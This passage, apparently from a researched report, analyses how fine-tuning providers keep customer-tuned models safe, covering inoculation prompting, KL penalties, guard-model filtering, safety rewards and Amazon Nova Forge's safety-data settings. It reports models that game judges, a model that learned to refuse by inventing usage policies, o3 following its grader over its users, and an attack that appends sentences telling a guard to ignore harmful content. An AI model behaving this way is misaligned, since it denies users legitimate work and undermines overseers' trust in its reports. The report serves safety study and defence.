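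Customers write their own system prompts, so a provider could not rule out such accidents, but it might test for them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring back the most bad behavior tend to produce internal activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt. A provider could use that similarity to choose its test prompts. Rewording the inoculation prompt does not seem to be enough to prevent these accidents. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version built around an invented word, but English synonyms for the word, or prompts that negated it, often brought the bad behavior back.

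Repairing the model after training also leaves some misalignment, though much less. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* used up to 10,000, but with the coding prompt, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The paper concludes that all these methods may still be worth using, because they often remove misalignment that appears without a cue and make it rarer with one.

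### Blocking features and stopping early

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) propose a more selective penalty than the KL penalty. They identified 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B for which strengthening the feature made the model misbehave and weakening it made the model behave better. Their penalty applies only when fine-tuning pushes one of these features further in the harmful direction than it was in the original model. Across six kinds of harmful data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. Like Kaczér and colleagues, they count it as a success when the model keeps giving the bad advice it was trained on.

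They report that their method balanced safety and task performance better than the KL penalty, persona-vector steering or inoculation prompting. They did not compare it with interleaved data, the method Kaczér and colleagues prefer, so it is unclear which of the two works better. They also found that misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs, even under a strong penalty, apparently because the model developed other internal routes to the same behavior. Kaczér and colleagues trained for only one epoch, but customers often train for several, and nobody has shown that the 94.3% reduction would last that long.

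A provider might get much of the benefit by stopping training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of several models every few steps as they learned to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before any broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven misaligned runs (71%), the provider could have stopped before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Seven runs is a small sample, but a check on medical data showed the same pattern.

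Early stopping adds no objective of the provider's own, but it requires testing several saved copies of each model. Like interleaving, it leaves the narrow harm in place. It also changes the job, and a customer who ordered three epochs but received the model from halfway through the second would want to know, particularly if the last part of the task mattered most.

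## Letting a model judge the training data or the answers

The KL penalty limits what the model learns from every token of the customer's data, useful or harmful. A provider that could identify the harmful parts could limit learning from only those. Providers usually use a guard model for this. They can use its output to drop whole examples, change how much the model learns from each part of an example, or adjust the reward in reinforcement fine-tuning.

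### Dropping whole examples

Dropping the examples a model flags as harmful lets the fine-tuning job go ahead with the rest, whereas screening before a job rejects the whole file. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested dropping in the worst case, a customer who submits only harmful examples. They measured safety as the share of answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that GPT-4o judged safe. Llama-3.2-1B scored 90.2% before fine-tuning and 3.3% after fine-tuning without filtering. When IBM's guard model Granite Guardian filtered the data first, it scored 79.2% after fine-tuning.

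Granite Guardian missed 3% of the harmful examples, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 18%. The model trained on the examples Llama Guard 3 let through scored 56.3%.

The guard has to read the request and the answer together because some answers are harmful only in context. "Here is a sample script" is harmless after a request to sort a list but not after a request to break into a database. Other answers are only partly harmful. Peng and colleagues give the example of an answer that refuses to write a database exploit, then offers a script for robbing a bank's customers, then refuses again. If the provider keeps this example, the model learns the script along with the refusals, but dropping it removes the refusals too.

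An attacker can exploit this all-or-nothing choice. The researchers ended every harmful answer with two sentences claiming that it contained nothing harmful and telling the reader to ignore what came before. Granite Guardian then missed 34% of the examples, and the tuned model's safety fell to 14.8%.

False alarms would hurt honest customers. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged more than a tenth of HelpSteer, the ordinary dataset that Egler and colleagues ran through it. A provider that silently dropped the flagged examples would have left out more than a tenth of the data the customer paid to train on.

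### Scoring an answer as it unfolds

Peng and colleagues' alternative keeps every example. They give the guard the request and the first five tokens of the answer, then the request and the first ten tokens, and so on to the end. Each time, they take the guard's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and turn them into a probability, which they call the STAR score:

STAR = e^(safe score) / (e^(safe score) + e^(unsafe score))

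Raw scores of 3 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe" give a STAR score of 0.95, while raw scores of 0 and 2 give 0.12. In the answer about the database, the score rises during the first refusal and drops sharply at the script. The attacker's two misleading sentences at the end come too late to help the attack, because they raise the score only for the last few tokens.

The score then sets the loss for each token in that group of five:

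token loss = STAR × ordinary loss + (1 − STAR) × λ × KL divergence from the original model

Peng and colleagues set λ to 0.5. At a STAR score of 0.95, the ordinary loss has a weight of 0.95 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.025. At a score of 0.12, they are 0.12 and 0.44. The model therefore learns the customer's wording where the answer looks safe and stays close to the original model's predictions where it looks unsafe.

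The table compares the methods on Llama-3.2-1B. The second job simulates an honest customer whose math data (GSM8K) is 5% harmful by accident. "Penalty on first tokens" refers to Deep Token, an earlier method that applies a strong KL penalty to the first five tokens of every answer.

| Training method | Safety, all data harmful | Safety, 5% harmful | Math accuracy, 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.3% | 4.2% | 33.0% |
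| Dropping whole examples | 79.2% | 55.2% | 34.6% |
| Penalty on first tokens | 51.5% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| STAR weighting | 89.4% | 95.0% | 36.4% |

In the all-harmful job, the model scored about the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with STAR weighting (47.3%) as with ordinary fine-tuning (47.2%). STAR also withstood the misleading sentences, scoring 84.6%, compared with 14.8% for dropping examples. Peng and colleagues tried it on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on purely harmful data, Llama-2-7B was as safe on AdvBench as before (99.8%), and Llama-3.1-8B became safer, rising from 73.7% to 86.2%.

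The advantage shrinks if the provider has safety examples to mix in. In a job with nine parts math, one part harmful data and one part safety examples, plain mixing gave 89.5% safety and 35.0% math accuracy. Adding STAR weighting raised safety to 97.5%, with math accuracy at 35.1%. Dropping flagged examples instead gave 94.2% safety and 35.6% math accuracy. A provider that already mixes in safety examples might reasonably decide the simpler filter is enough.

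Scoring with Granite Guardian took 15 to 26 seconds per 100 examples on eight graphics processors, so a file of 5,000 would take roughly 12 to 22 minutes. Scoring after every token instead of every fifth took more than four times as long and made the model slightly safer.

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm:

harm after tuning ≤ harm before tuning + √(2ε) + δ

Here harm is the probability of a harmful answer, ε is the average KL divergence over a whole answer, and δ is the guard's worst miss rate on any harmful group of tokens. The limit guarantees little in practice, so the case for the method rests on the experiments. Once ε reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least 1, which no probability can exceed anyway, and learning a new task can easily push ε past that point.

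Those experiments did not measure overrefusal or include a task like the hate-speech classifier described earlier. In that task, the guard would read a vile comment followed by the answer "hateful." If it gave the pair a low score, the KL penalty would keep the model close to its original prediction for the word the customer wanted it to learn. The classifier would then learn least from the most vile comments, even though the customer's file would be unchanged.

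Later work also favors judging parts of an answer. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that harmful signals cluster in the first tokens of an answer but occur throughout it, and that selecting tokens produces safer and more useful models than selecting whole examples. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) finds the tokens that matter for safety by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version, then constrains those tokens more strongly. On models with up to 9 billion parameters, task accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but 13.5–29.5% of attacks on one benchmark still succeeded.

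### Adding a safety score to the reward

In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, the customer writes the judge's instructions. In the security-policy example described earlier, the instructions define each score and include the policy and some sample ratings. OpenAI says the reward figures it reports come from "the graders you defined," and its guide doesn't mention adding a safety term to the reward.

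If a provider did add one, its effect would depend on the weight μ (mu):

reward = customer's score + μ × safety score

Suppose the model writes two answers to the same prompt. The first gets 0.9 from the customer's grader and 0.2 for safety, and the second gets 0.7 and 0.9. Their rewards are 0.9 + 0.2μ and 0.7 + 0.9μ, so the second answer gets the higher reward when μ exceeds about 0.29. For example, the first answer is ahead at μ = 0.2, with 0.94 to the second's 0.88, but behind at μ = 0.5, with 1.00 to 1.15.

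The switch can be abrupt. GRPO, a common training method, scores each answer to a prompt by subtracting the average reward of all the answers to that prompt and dividing by the spread of their rewards. With only two answers, the better one always scores +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards were. Raising μ from 0.28 to 0.29 would therefore fully reverse the training on this prompt. With more answers per prompt, the change is more gradual.

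Even a tiny μ can matter when the customer's scores are tied. If the customer's grader only passes or fails answers, and all the answers to a prompt pass, GRPO normally learns nothing from that prompt. With the safety term added, the safety judge's scores alone determine which of those answers are reinforced, and GRPO scales up the small differences between them when it divides by the spread of the rewards. The same would happen on a hard task where every answer fails. OpenAI's guide does not say whether its service scales rewards this way.

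### How often judges are wrong

In the example, the first answer may have been safe, and the judge may have scored it 0.2 only because it dealt with a dangerous subject. Training would then make the model less likely to give the customer's preferred answer, but no safer.

Model judges are least dependable on some subjects that businesses care about. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged 356 answers. Most of the answers dealt with automated decisions about people or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 dealt with violence and other obvious harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the first group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o mini gave every answer in that group the same safety verdict.

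Training a bank's model on Haiku's scores would push the model away from the subject the bank wanted it to handle. Training on GPT-4o mini's scores would have no effect, because every answer got the same score, so training would not favor any of them.

The researchers also translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the safety question, the other five judges scored 0.09 to 0.58 for the advice group, and all five scored higher on violence. The low scores are partly due to some judges rarely changing their verdict, because this measure tends to be low when nearly all the labels are the same.

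*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels of 6,642 answers that models had given under attack to test four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3. When half the answers were harmful, the judges were right less than 60% of the time on average. The test was unusually hard because another judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, which removed easy cases such as plain refusals. Using several judges may not help, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

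Some judges mostly raise false alarms, while others mostly miss violations. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge made 43 false alarms and only 3 misses on 500 answers. All 43 false alarms were clear refusals followed by something harmless, such as prevention advice or a legitimate alternative. A model trained on that judge's scores would learn to refuse without explaining, and Kim and Kim found that such refusals make models rely on superficial cues. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 112 false alarms and 2 misses in one part of its audit. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgments about human rights, three judges' errors were mostly missed violations. For one of them, misses outnumbered false alarms by as much as twenty to one.

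### Training a model to please a judge

Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse, because the model tries many answers and repeats whatever scores well. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured this on school math problems with known answers. The judge decided whether a solution was correct without seeing the right answer. All the figures below are for one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 61% of the problems before this training.

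| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before → after | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% |

Stronger judges were harder to fool, but none of them made the model detectably better at math. When Wang instead rewarded answers for being correct, accuracy rose by about five points. The answers that fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge were coherent. For example, one worked through a problem correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

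A model can also learn to get high scores from a judge by refusing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a judge that reasons before scoring. The judge's instructions stressed helpfulness and accuracy as well as harmlessness. The model learned to say that the request broke a usage policy, invent a matching policy, and declare its own refusal appropriate. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the trained model's responses to creative-writing requests were preferred over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

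Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, probably longer than most customers would, and the judge was the model's only source of reward. A customer's own grader would normally mark down a refusal. But if a provider checks a tuned model with another judge, a model that refuses almost everything could still pass with an excellent score.

*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports on models tuned with a guard model's signal. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, became less harmful and more helpful. Smaller models became less harmful but less helpful, and in the worst case the helpfulness score fell from 2.37 to 1.53.

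A provider can partly predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket. They multiplied how often the untrained model gives each such answer by how often the judge accepts it. If the model gives one worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the product is 2.4%. An answer given 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time has a product of 0.9%, so the model should exploit the first answer sooner.

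This product identified the first flaw exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in only 6. Lyu and colleagues got these results only after teaching the model to give worthless answers more often. Without that step, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps, so it may never occur in a short job. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

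A quirk in a reward can give a model a lasting habit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. A reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal, but according to its *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and that model had the habit too. OpenAI took that long even with full access to its own rewards, so a customer who didn't know that the provider had added a reward would have little chance of tracing such a habit.

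Training may also affect whose wishes a model follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about what its grader and its user or developer wanted, and the models often did what they believed the grader wanted. The training run was very large, so the result may not carry over to a customer's job, but it is a reason to be careful about giving a customer's model a second grader.

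### Models that judge their own training

A provider that doesn't want to run a separate guard model can use self-judging, in which the model being trained, or a closely related one, scores the data or the answers by the provider's rules. This is convenient, but the judge may miss the faults that the model already has.

There is some evidence that models judge their own answers, and those of related models, leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models tend to rate an answer as less harmful when it is presented as their own, and that this shift is larger in smaller and open models. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a Gemini judge gave its own model's answers an average of 4.14 for psychological safety, while judges from two other companies gave the same answers 3.16. The Gemini judge also flagged 9.7% of responses to people in crisis as failures, compared with 30.8% for Claude. *CAREBench*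 (2026), a child-safety test, found that judges were modestly lenient towards models of the same family, after allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's quality.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews several other studies in which models' preference for their own answers shrinks or disappears under better controls. In one, 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. A provider would have to measure the bias of the particular model it uses.

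The effect of a judge's bias toward its own writing also depends on the kind of job. If the judge adds the same bonus to everything the model writes, GRPO cancels the bonus because it compares the answers only with one another. Training suffers when the judge cannot distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer usually supplies the answers, so the bias matters less unless the customer generated them with the same model.

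A judge that changes during training is even riskier, because the customer's data may weaken its ability to judge that data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that after harmful fine-tuning, three code models complied with most harmful requests, but a simple classifier using their internal activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. So reading the model's activations might work better than asking the model to judge. A frozen copy of the original model would be safer, because the customer's data cannot change its judgment.

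### Judges the customer can read

Suppose an insurer trains a model to tell policyholders whether a claim is worth making, and the provider's judge gives low scores to financial advice. If the insurer can read the judge's instructions, it can find the rule against financial advice before the job starts and ask for an exception. If it can also run the judge on a few hundred answers that its staff have approved, it can count how many get low scores. If the judge were hidden, the insurer would get a model that gives vague answers and wouldn't know why. It might add more examples of clear advice, but the judge would give low scores to the answers those examples encourage.

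The customer would need to see the scores as well as the rules. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave all six judges the same instructions and got conflicting verdicts, and Liu and colleagues' instructions did not include any request for invented policies. OpenAI already reports each grader's average score separately when a job uses several, so a provider could report its own safety score the same way, along with the value of μ. Lyu and colleagues' check requires access to both the judge and the starting model, so only the provider can run it if the judge is secret.

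A provider could keep its choice of guard secret, as with BackdoorAlign's prefix, and still publish the guard's rules, weight in the training and error rates on ordinary business data. The misleading sentences that fooled Granite Guardian had almost no effect on Llama Guard, so an attacker who doesn't know which guard the provider uses has a harder job.

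## Amazon Nova Forge: safety data the customer can see and adjust

Amazon's Nova Forge service lets customers decide how much of Amazon's safety data goes into their fine-tuning jobs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, announced the service in *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). Customers use it to train their own versions of Nova, Amazon's family of models, on a mix of their own data and data that Amazon has selected. SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025) gave the price as $100,000 a year, and Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) listed Booking.com, Reddit and Sony among the early customers.

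AWS now also lets customers tune open-weight models and a newer Amazon model called Ergo. Its product page, *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, describes mixing in Amazon's data only for Nova Forge.

### Setting the mix

The customer sets its own share of the training data, and the makeup of Amazon's share, in a configuration file. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* guide for Nova Forge includes an example for Nova 1.0, the first generation of the models, in which half the data comes from the customer and half from Amazon. Amazon's half is split into ten categories whose percentages must add up to 100, including conversation (51%), following instructions (13%), translation (9%) and "rai," for responsible AI (1%). AWS describes the "rai" data as scenarios that emphasize ethical principles, safety and responsible use of technology.

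The 1% applies only to Amazon's half of the mix:

safety share = (1 − customer's share) × rai share = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%

In a mix of 10,000 examples, 5,000 would therefore come from the customer, 4,950 from Amazon's other categories and 50 from the safety category. In the mixed objective described earlier, λ would be 1 for all of Amazon's data but 0.01 for its safety data.

Three other examples in the guide also give the customer half the mix, but the safety share varies.

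| AWS's example | Safety data, as a share of Amazon's half | Safety examples per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0, text | 1% | 50 |
| Nova 1.0, text with images and video | 3% | 150 |
| Nova 2.0, text | 1.5% | 75 |
| Nova 2.0, text with images and video | No safety category | 0 |

The 1.5% combines "rai" with a second category, "reasoning-rai," which covers step-by-step reasoning about ethical decisions. The zero in the last row may be slightly too low, because that mix includes a general text category drawn from Amazon's text-only data, which could contain some safety examples.

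Customers can see the data categories and their shares, but apparently not the examples. AWS calls the data proprietary, gives each category a one-line description, and describes no way to view the examples. Customers therefore can't tell whether the safety examples are stock refusals or reasoned ones, a difference that strongly affected false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments. They also can't tell whether the conversation category contains refusals too. Nova 2.0 has an "identity" category that teaches consistent character traits and values, so a customer who removes the "rai" category may still be training on Amazon's idea of good behavior.

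AWS also doesn't specify whether the percentages count examples or tokens. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the percentages count examples, which could overstate the weight of short refusals.

Even so, this is more open than anything OpenAI or Microsoft describes. It amounts to per-job disclosure, and the customer also chooses the amount of safety data. AWS keeps the text of the examples private, which is the part with the best case for secrecy.

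A customer can also measure how Amazon's data affects the model. AWS suggests doing short training runs with Amazon's share at 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, then picking the best result. The same approach would work for the safety category alone. The forum operator with the hate-speech classifier could train with "rai" at 0, 1 and 5, then count how many hateful comments each model refuses to label. In a testimonial on AWS's product page, Reddit's chief technology officer, Chris Slowe, describes a similar use of Nova Forge, replacing several content-moderation models with one. He doesn't mention how much safety data Reddit included.

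### AWS's test on customer comments

AWS has published one experiment on what mixing does, in *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026). Its China Applied Science team trained Nova 2 Lite to sort customer comments by subject, using more than 16,000 comments and a four-level system of labels with 1,420 categories at the lowest level. The task was hard because there were only about 11 comments per category.

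The team measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the true labels it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It measured general knowledge with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam questions used in several of the studies above.

| Training data | F1 on comments | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
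| None (original model) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Customer data only | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 75% customer data, 25% Amazon data | about 0.51 | 0.74 |

Training on the comments alone raised F1 by 17 points but cut MMLU accuracy by 28 points. Since guessing would score about 25%, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Some of the drop may reflect answer format rather than lost knowledge, because a model trained only to label comments might stop answering exam questions in the expected form. When Amazon's data made up a quarter of the training mix, the model kept nearly all of its MMLU score and still gained 12 points on the comments.

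The customer thus gave up about 30% of the improvement it was paying for. A company that wants a model only to sort comments has no use for exam questions and would do better with its own data alone. A company that also wants the model to answer follow-up questions or write summaries would probably accept the smaller improvement.

This experiment tested mixing in general, not the effect of safety data, and neither score measures harmful answers or refusals of harmless requests. If 1% of Amazon's 25% share had been safety data, it would have made up 0.25% of the mix, and its effect would have been impossible to separate from that of the other 24.75%. AWS's launch post says mixing helps a model keep its "safety benefits" along with its general skills, but these scores can't support the claim about safety. AWS also sells the service and ran the test itself, on a single task.

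The experiment suggests why customers might knowingly accept a provider's data. Most of the data Amazon adds is meant to protect abilities the customer wants. The safety examples are a small part of a package with an obvious benefit, so Amazon has little need to hide them.

### Starting from a model without safety training

Nova Forge customers can start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during Amazon's training. According to AWS's guide, safety training comes in the last stage, so only the final checkpoint has been through it.

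AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to start from the final checkpoint and add none of Amazon's data. The model then starts with safeguards, but the fine-tuning job contains no safety examples to preserve them. For customers who also want good general performance, AWS recommends starting from an earlier checkpoint and mixing in Amazon's data. The safety category of that data matters much more in this case, because the model has never been through Amazon's safety training.

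The amount of safety data that preserves a model's refusals may be too small to teach them. The closest comparison is Bianchi and colleagues' work on models with no earlier safety training. Harmful answers only began to fall at about 0.5% safety data, the share in AWS's Nova 1.0 example, and a substantial reduction took at least 2.4%. A Nova Forge customer whose own data makes up half the training mix would have to set "rai" to almost 5 instead of 1 to reach 2.4% of the whole mix. Bianchi and colleagues used small open models from 2023, and Amazon's safety examples may be better than theirs, so the customer would need to test how much is enough.

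### A safety share of zero

AWS tells customers to set a category's share to 0% to exclude it, and they can do this for the safety data too. Setting the share of customer data to 100% removes all of Amazon's data. Customers get no safety data by default, because they have to add the mixing settings to the file themselves.

Some customers may leave out Amazon's safety data without having decided to. The worked example in AWS's *Nova Data Mixing*, the documentation for its Python tools, combines 70% customer data with 30% Amazon data, all of it code and math. The documentation lists nine available categories, followed by "etc.," but the safety category, "rai," is not among them. A developer who copied the example would train a model on thousands of Amazon's examples, none of them from the safety category.

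An adjustable share of safety data helps honest customers, who are probably the large majority. They can use it to prevent accidental damage and lower it when it interferes with legitimate work such as moderation. It can't stop a hostile customer, who would set it to zero, and it helps honest ones only if they know that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A default of 1% would protect customers who had never thought about the problem, and they could still see and lower it.

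The price and the sales process probably discourage some attackers, but they don't stop customers from weakening a model's safety training by accident. A Nova Forge subscription costs far more than Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it ties the model to a business account.

### The "robust adaptation method"

Besides letting customers control the safety data, AWS says in its Nova Forge guide that it uses "a robust adaptation method" to minimize changes to its base models' safety and fairness protections and to limit the effect on tasks the model was not customized for. AWS doesn't explain how the method works.

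Nearly the same sentence appears in *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) and *Amazon Titan Text Premier* (2025), two service cards in which AWS describes a model's uses and limits. The Titan card covers an earlier model as of May 2024. Both models are offered through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running hosted models, while Nova Forge training runs on a separate service, SageMaker AI. So AWS has used this wording for at least two generations of models and two services. None of the three documents explains what the method is.

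The phrase could refer to a KL penalty. In *Attribute controlled fine-tuning for large language models*, a paper on Amazon's research site, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) train a model on a customer-style dataset while penalizing its distance from a set of output probabilities that satisfies a chosen constraint, such as avoiding toxic text. But AWS doesn't link that paper to the method, and the phrase could equally refer to safety examples that AWS adds itself, to LoRA, or to a low learning rate.

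A low learning rate adds no aim of Amazon's own, but a KL penalty or extra safety examples would be an injected objective. In that case, the sentence in the documentation would be a general notice, since customers would know that AWS does something but not what or how strongly. A customer with a task as unusual as Kaczér and colleagues' altered arithmetic would want to know whether AWS uses a KL penalty.

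AWS also doesn't say how the method interacts with the customer's settings. If it adds safety examples even when a customer sets "rai" to zero, the zero is misleading. And if a customer starts from a checkpoint without safety training, the method has few protections to preserve.

The 28-point drop in MMLU accuracy in AWS's own experiment is a reason to doubt how well the method works, because the method is meant to limit this kind of damage to other tasks. Either AWS didn't use the method in that test or the method didn't prevent a large loss. The drop doesn't show whether safety suffered too, but customers have no published evidence that it was preserved.

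### Testing left to the customer

AWS describes safety as a responsibility it shares with its customers. Customers must test the finished application on data that represents its real use and decide whether the results are safe and fair enough. For Nova 2 Lite, AWS says that customers who customize the model are also responsible for adding suitable guardrails. AWS's *Service Terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for ensuring that their use complies with the law and AWS's Responsible AI Policy.

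OpenAI and Microsoft test the tuned model themselves and block it if it fails. AWS instead offers safety benchmarks in its Nova Forge guide that customers can run to compare their model with the original, but it sets no score a model must reach. It also promises in its terms not to access a customer's Nova model except where necessary to provide the service or comply with the law. Nova Forge customers should therefore avoid the unexplained rejections that many users report on OpenAI's forum, but a customer who skips the tests may deploy an unsafe model without knowing it.

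There are good reasons to give customers part of this work. A bank knows better than Amazon which questions its customers ask, and Kaczér and colleagues' results show that a general safety test can miss harm in the subject the model was trained on. But customers can only test the model's behavior. If it starts refusing legitimate questions, they can repeat the training without the safety category to check whether that was the cause. They can't do the same for the robust adaptation method, because they have no setting for it.

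Customers also have to measure part of the baseline themselves. AWS reports that Nova 2 Lite gave safe responses to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harm. It also tested harmless prompts, but its card for the model doesn't include the refusal rate. AWS published both rates for the older Titan model, which gave 0.68% harmful responses and declined 2.1% of harmless prompts. A customer who wants to know whether tuning made Nova 2 Lite more likely to refuse would first have to test the untuned model.

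### Controls when the model is in use

If a customer has removed the safety data, Amazon can rely only on protections that operate while people use the model. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes a separate "output model" that moderates the main model's responses. Because the customer's training data can't weaken this second model, it defends against hostile customers better than any number of safety examples in a mix they control.

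But a filter works best behind a model that already refuses most harmful requests:

harmful answers that reach users = harmful answers the model gives × share the filter misses

AWS doesn't publish the output model's miss rate. Suppose it is 18%, the share of harmful examples that Llama Guard 3 missed in Peng and colleagues' test. If the tuned model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, 0.9% of those requests get a harmful answer past the filter. If the model has lost its safeguards and answers 80% harmfully, the figure rises to 14.4%, 16 times as many with the same filter. The filter may also miss more than usual when the harm is subtle. The guidelines for the first Nova models in AWS's *Responsible use* cover misinformation that endangers health, but subtly wrong medical advice is much harder to recognize than instructions for making a weapon.

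Some customers can relax the moderation. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) opened this option to businesses that AWS has approved because they need to process or generate sensitive content. There are four categories:

- safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
- sensitive content, such as profanity, nudity and bullying
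- fairness, which covers bias and culture
- security, which covers malware and other malicious content

Approved customers can allow security content alone, the other three categories together, or all four, but no other combination. A forum that only needs its model to handle profanity therefore also has to allow content about weapons and drugs. The option is available in one AWS region for the first-generation Nova Lite and Nova Pro, but not for the newer Nova 2 Lite.

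No customer can switch off certain controls, including those that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy. AWS gives these two as examples and doesn't publish a full list. It recommends that approved customers start from a checkpoint without safety training and consider adjusting the "rai" share to suit their needs. A security company that builds a tool for analyzing malware could have good reasons to do both. The resulting model may have very little protection beyond the mandatory controls, so the main safeguard is AWS's judgment of the customer.

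Protection may also depend on where the model runs. Approved customers use the relaxed settings through Bedrock. For models that run on SageMaker, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that may check inputs and outputs for harmful content. AWS blocks images that appear to show child sexual abuse. For other apparent violations, it may ask the customer for information and suspend access if the customer doesn't cooperate. The document mentions that some jobs may fail because of the model's responses, but doesn't make clear whether the output model checks every answer on SageMaker. If it doesn't, many harmful answers would reach users before AWS acted.

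AWS requires customers to get approval before relaxing its moderation, but they can remove the safety data from training without approval, using one line in a settings file. That makes sense if AWS regards the moderation filter as its main defense. It could require a minimum amount of safety data, for example by keeping "rai" at 1 or more unless a customer has a reason to go lower. The forum operator would then have to ask for an exception, and a hostile customer could still try to overwhelm the 50 safety examples with its own 5,000. But a developer who copied the code-and-math example would no longer leave out the safety data by accident.

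## Can a customer detect what the provider added?

Nova Forge customers can see the share of safety data in their settings file. Customers of most other hosted services would have to infer any addition from the limited information the service shows them, and a provider that wanted to hide the addition could leave most of that information unchanged.

### What the customer can observe

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, a reference page for developers, lists what a customer gets back from a job, including the settings, the random seed, the start and finish times, a file of results and the number of tokens trained on.

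The token count seems the easiest figure to check, because the customer can multiply the number of tokens in its file by the number of epochs, but it may not reveal the provider's additions. In the earlier job, with 5,000 customer answers of 200 tokens each and 250 added refusals of 20 tokens each, the answers would total 1,005,000 tokens per epoch instead of 1,000,000. The customer could easily mistake the extra 0.5% for formatting. OpenAI also defines its figure as the number of "billable" tokens, so under that definition a provider could leave out additions it didn't charge for and still report the figure accurately.

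Added refusals would also lower the average training loss if the model already refuses well, because its loss on them would be low. If the customer's examples have an average loss of 1.20, the refusals average 0.30, and refusals make up 4.8% of the training examples, the reported loss falls to about 1.16. But the customer doesn't know what the loss would have been without the refusals, and the provider could report the loss on the customer's examples alone. The refusals might also lengthen the job, for example from 500 training steps to 525 at ten examples per step, unless the provider fitted them into the existing batches.

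Customers can upload a validation file, a set of examples kept out of training, and OpenAI reports how well the model does on it. If the provider's addition interfered with the task, these results would be worse, and the provider could hide that only by falsifying them. But the customer has no results from a job without the addition to compare them with. Running the job again with the same seed doesn't help, because the provider would presumably add the same thing both times.

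OpenAI saves a usable checkpoint of the model after each epoch and keeps the last three. A customer could ask each one the same borderline questions and see whether refusals rise. But the customer's own data might cause a rise, and even the first checkpoint has already been trained for a full epoch with anything the provider added. The last checkpoint should match the finished model, so a difference between them would suggest that the provider had edited the weights after training. The provider could hide such an edit by making it to every checkpoint.

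The job's event log is even less useful for this purpose. It includes the results of OpenAI's safety checks, but the provider writes the log and can leave out any step.

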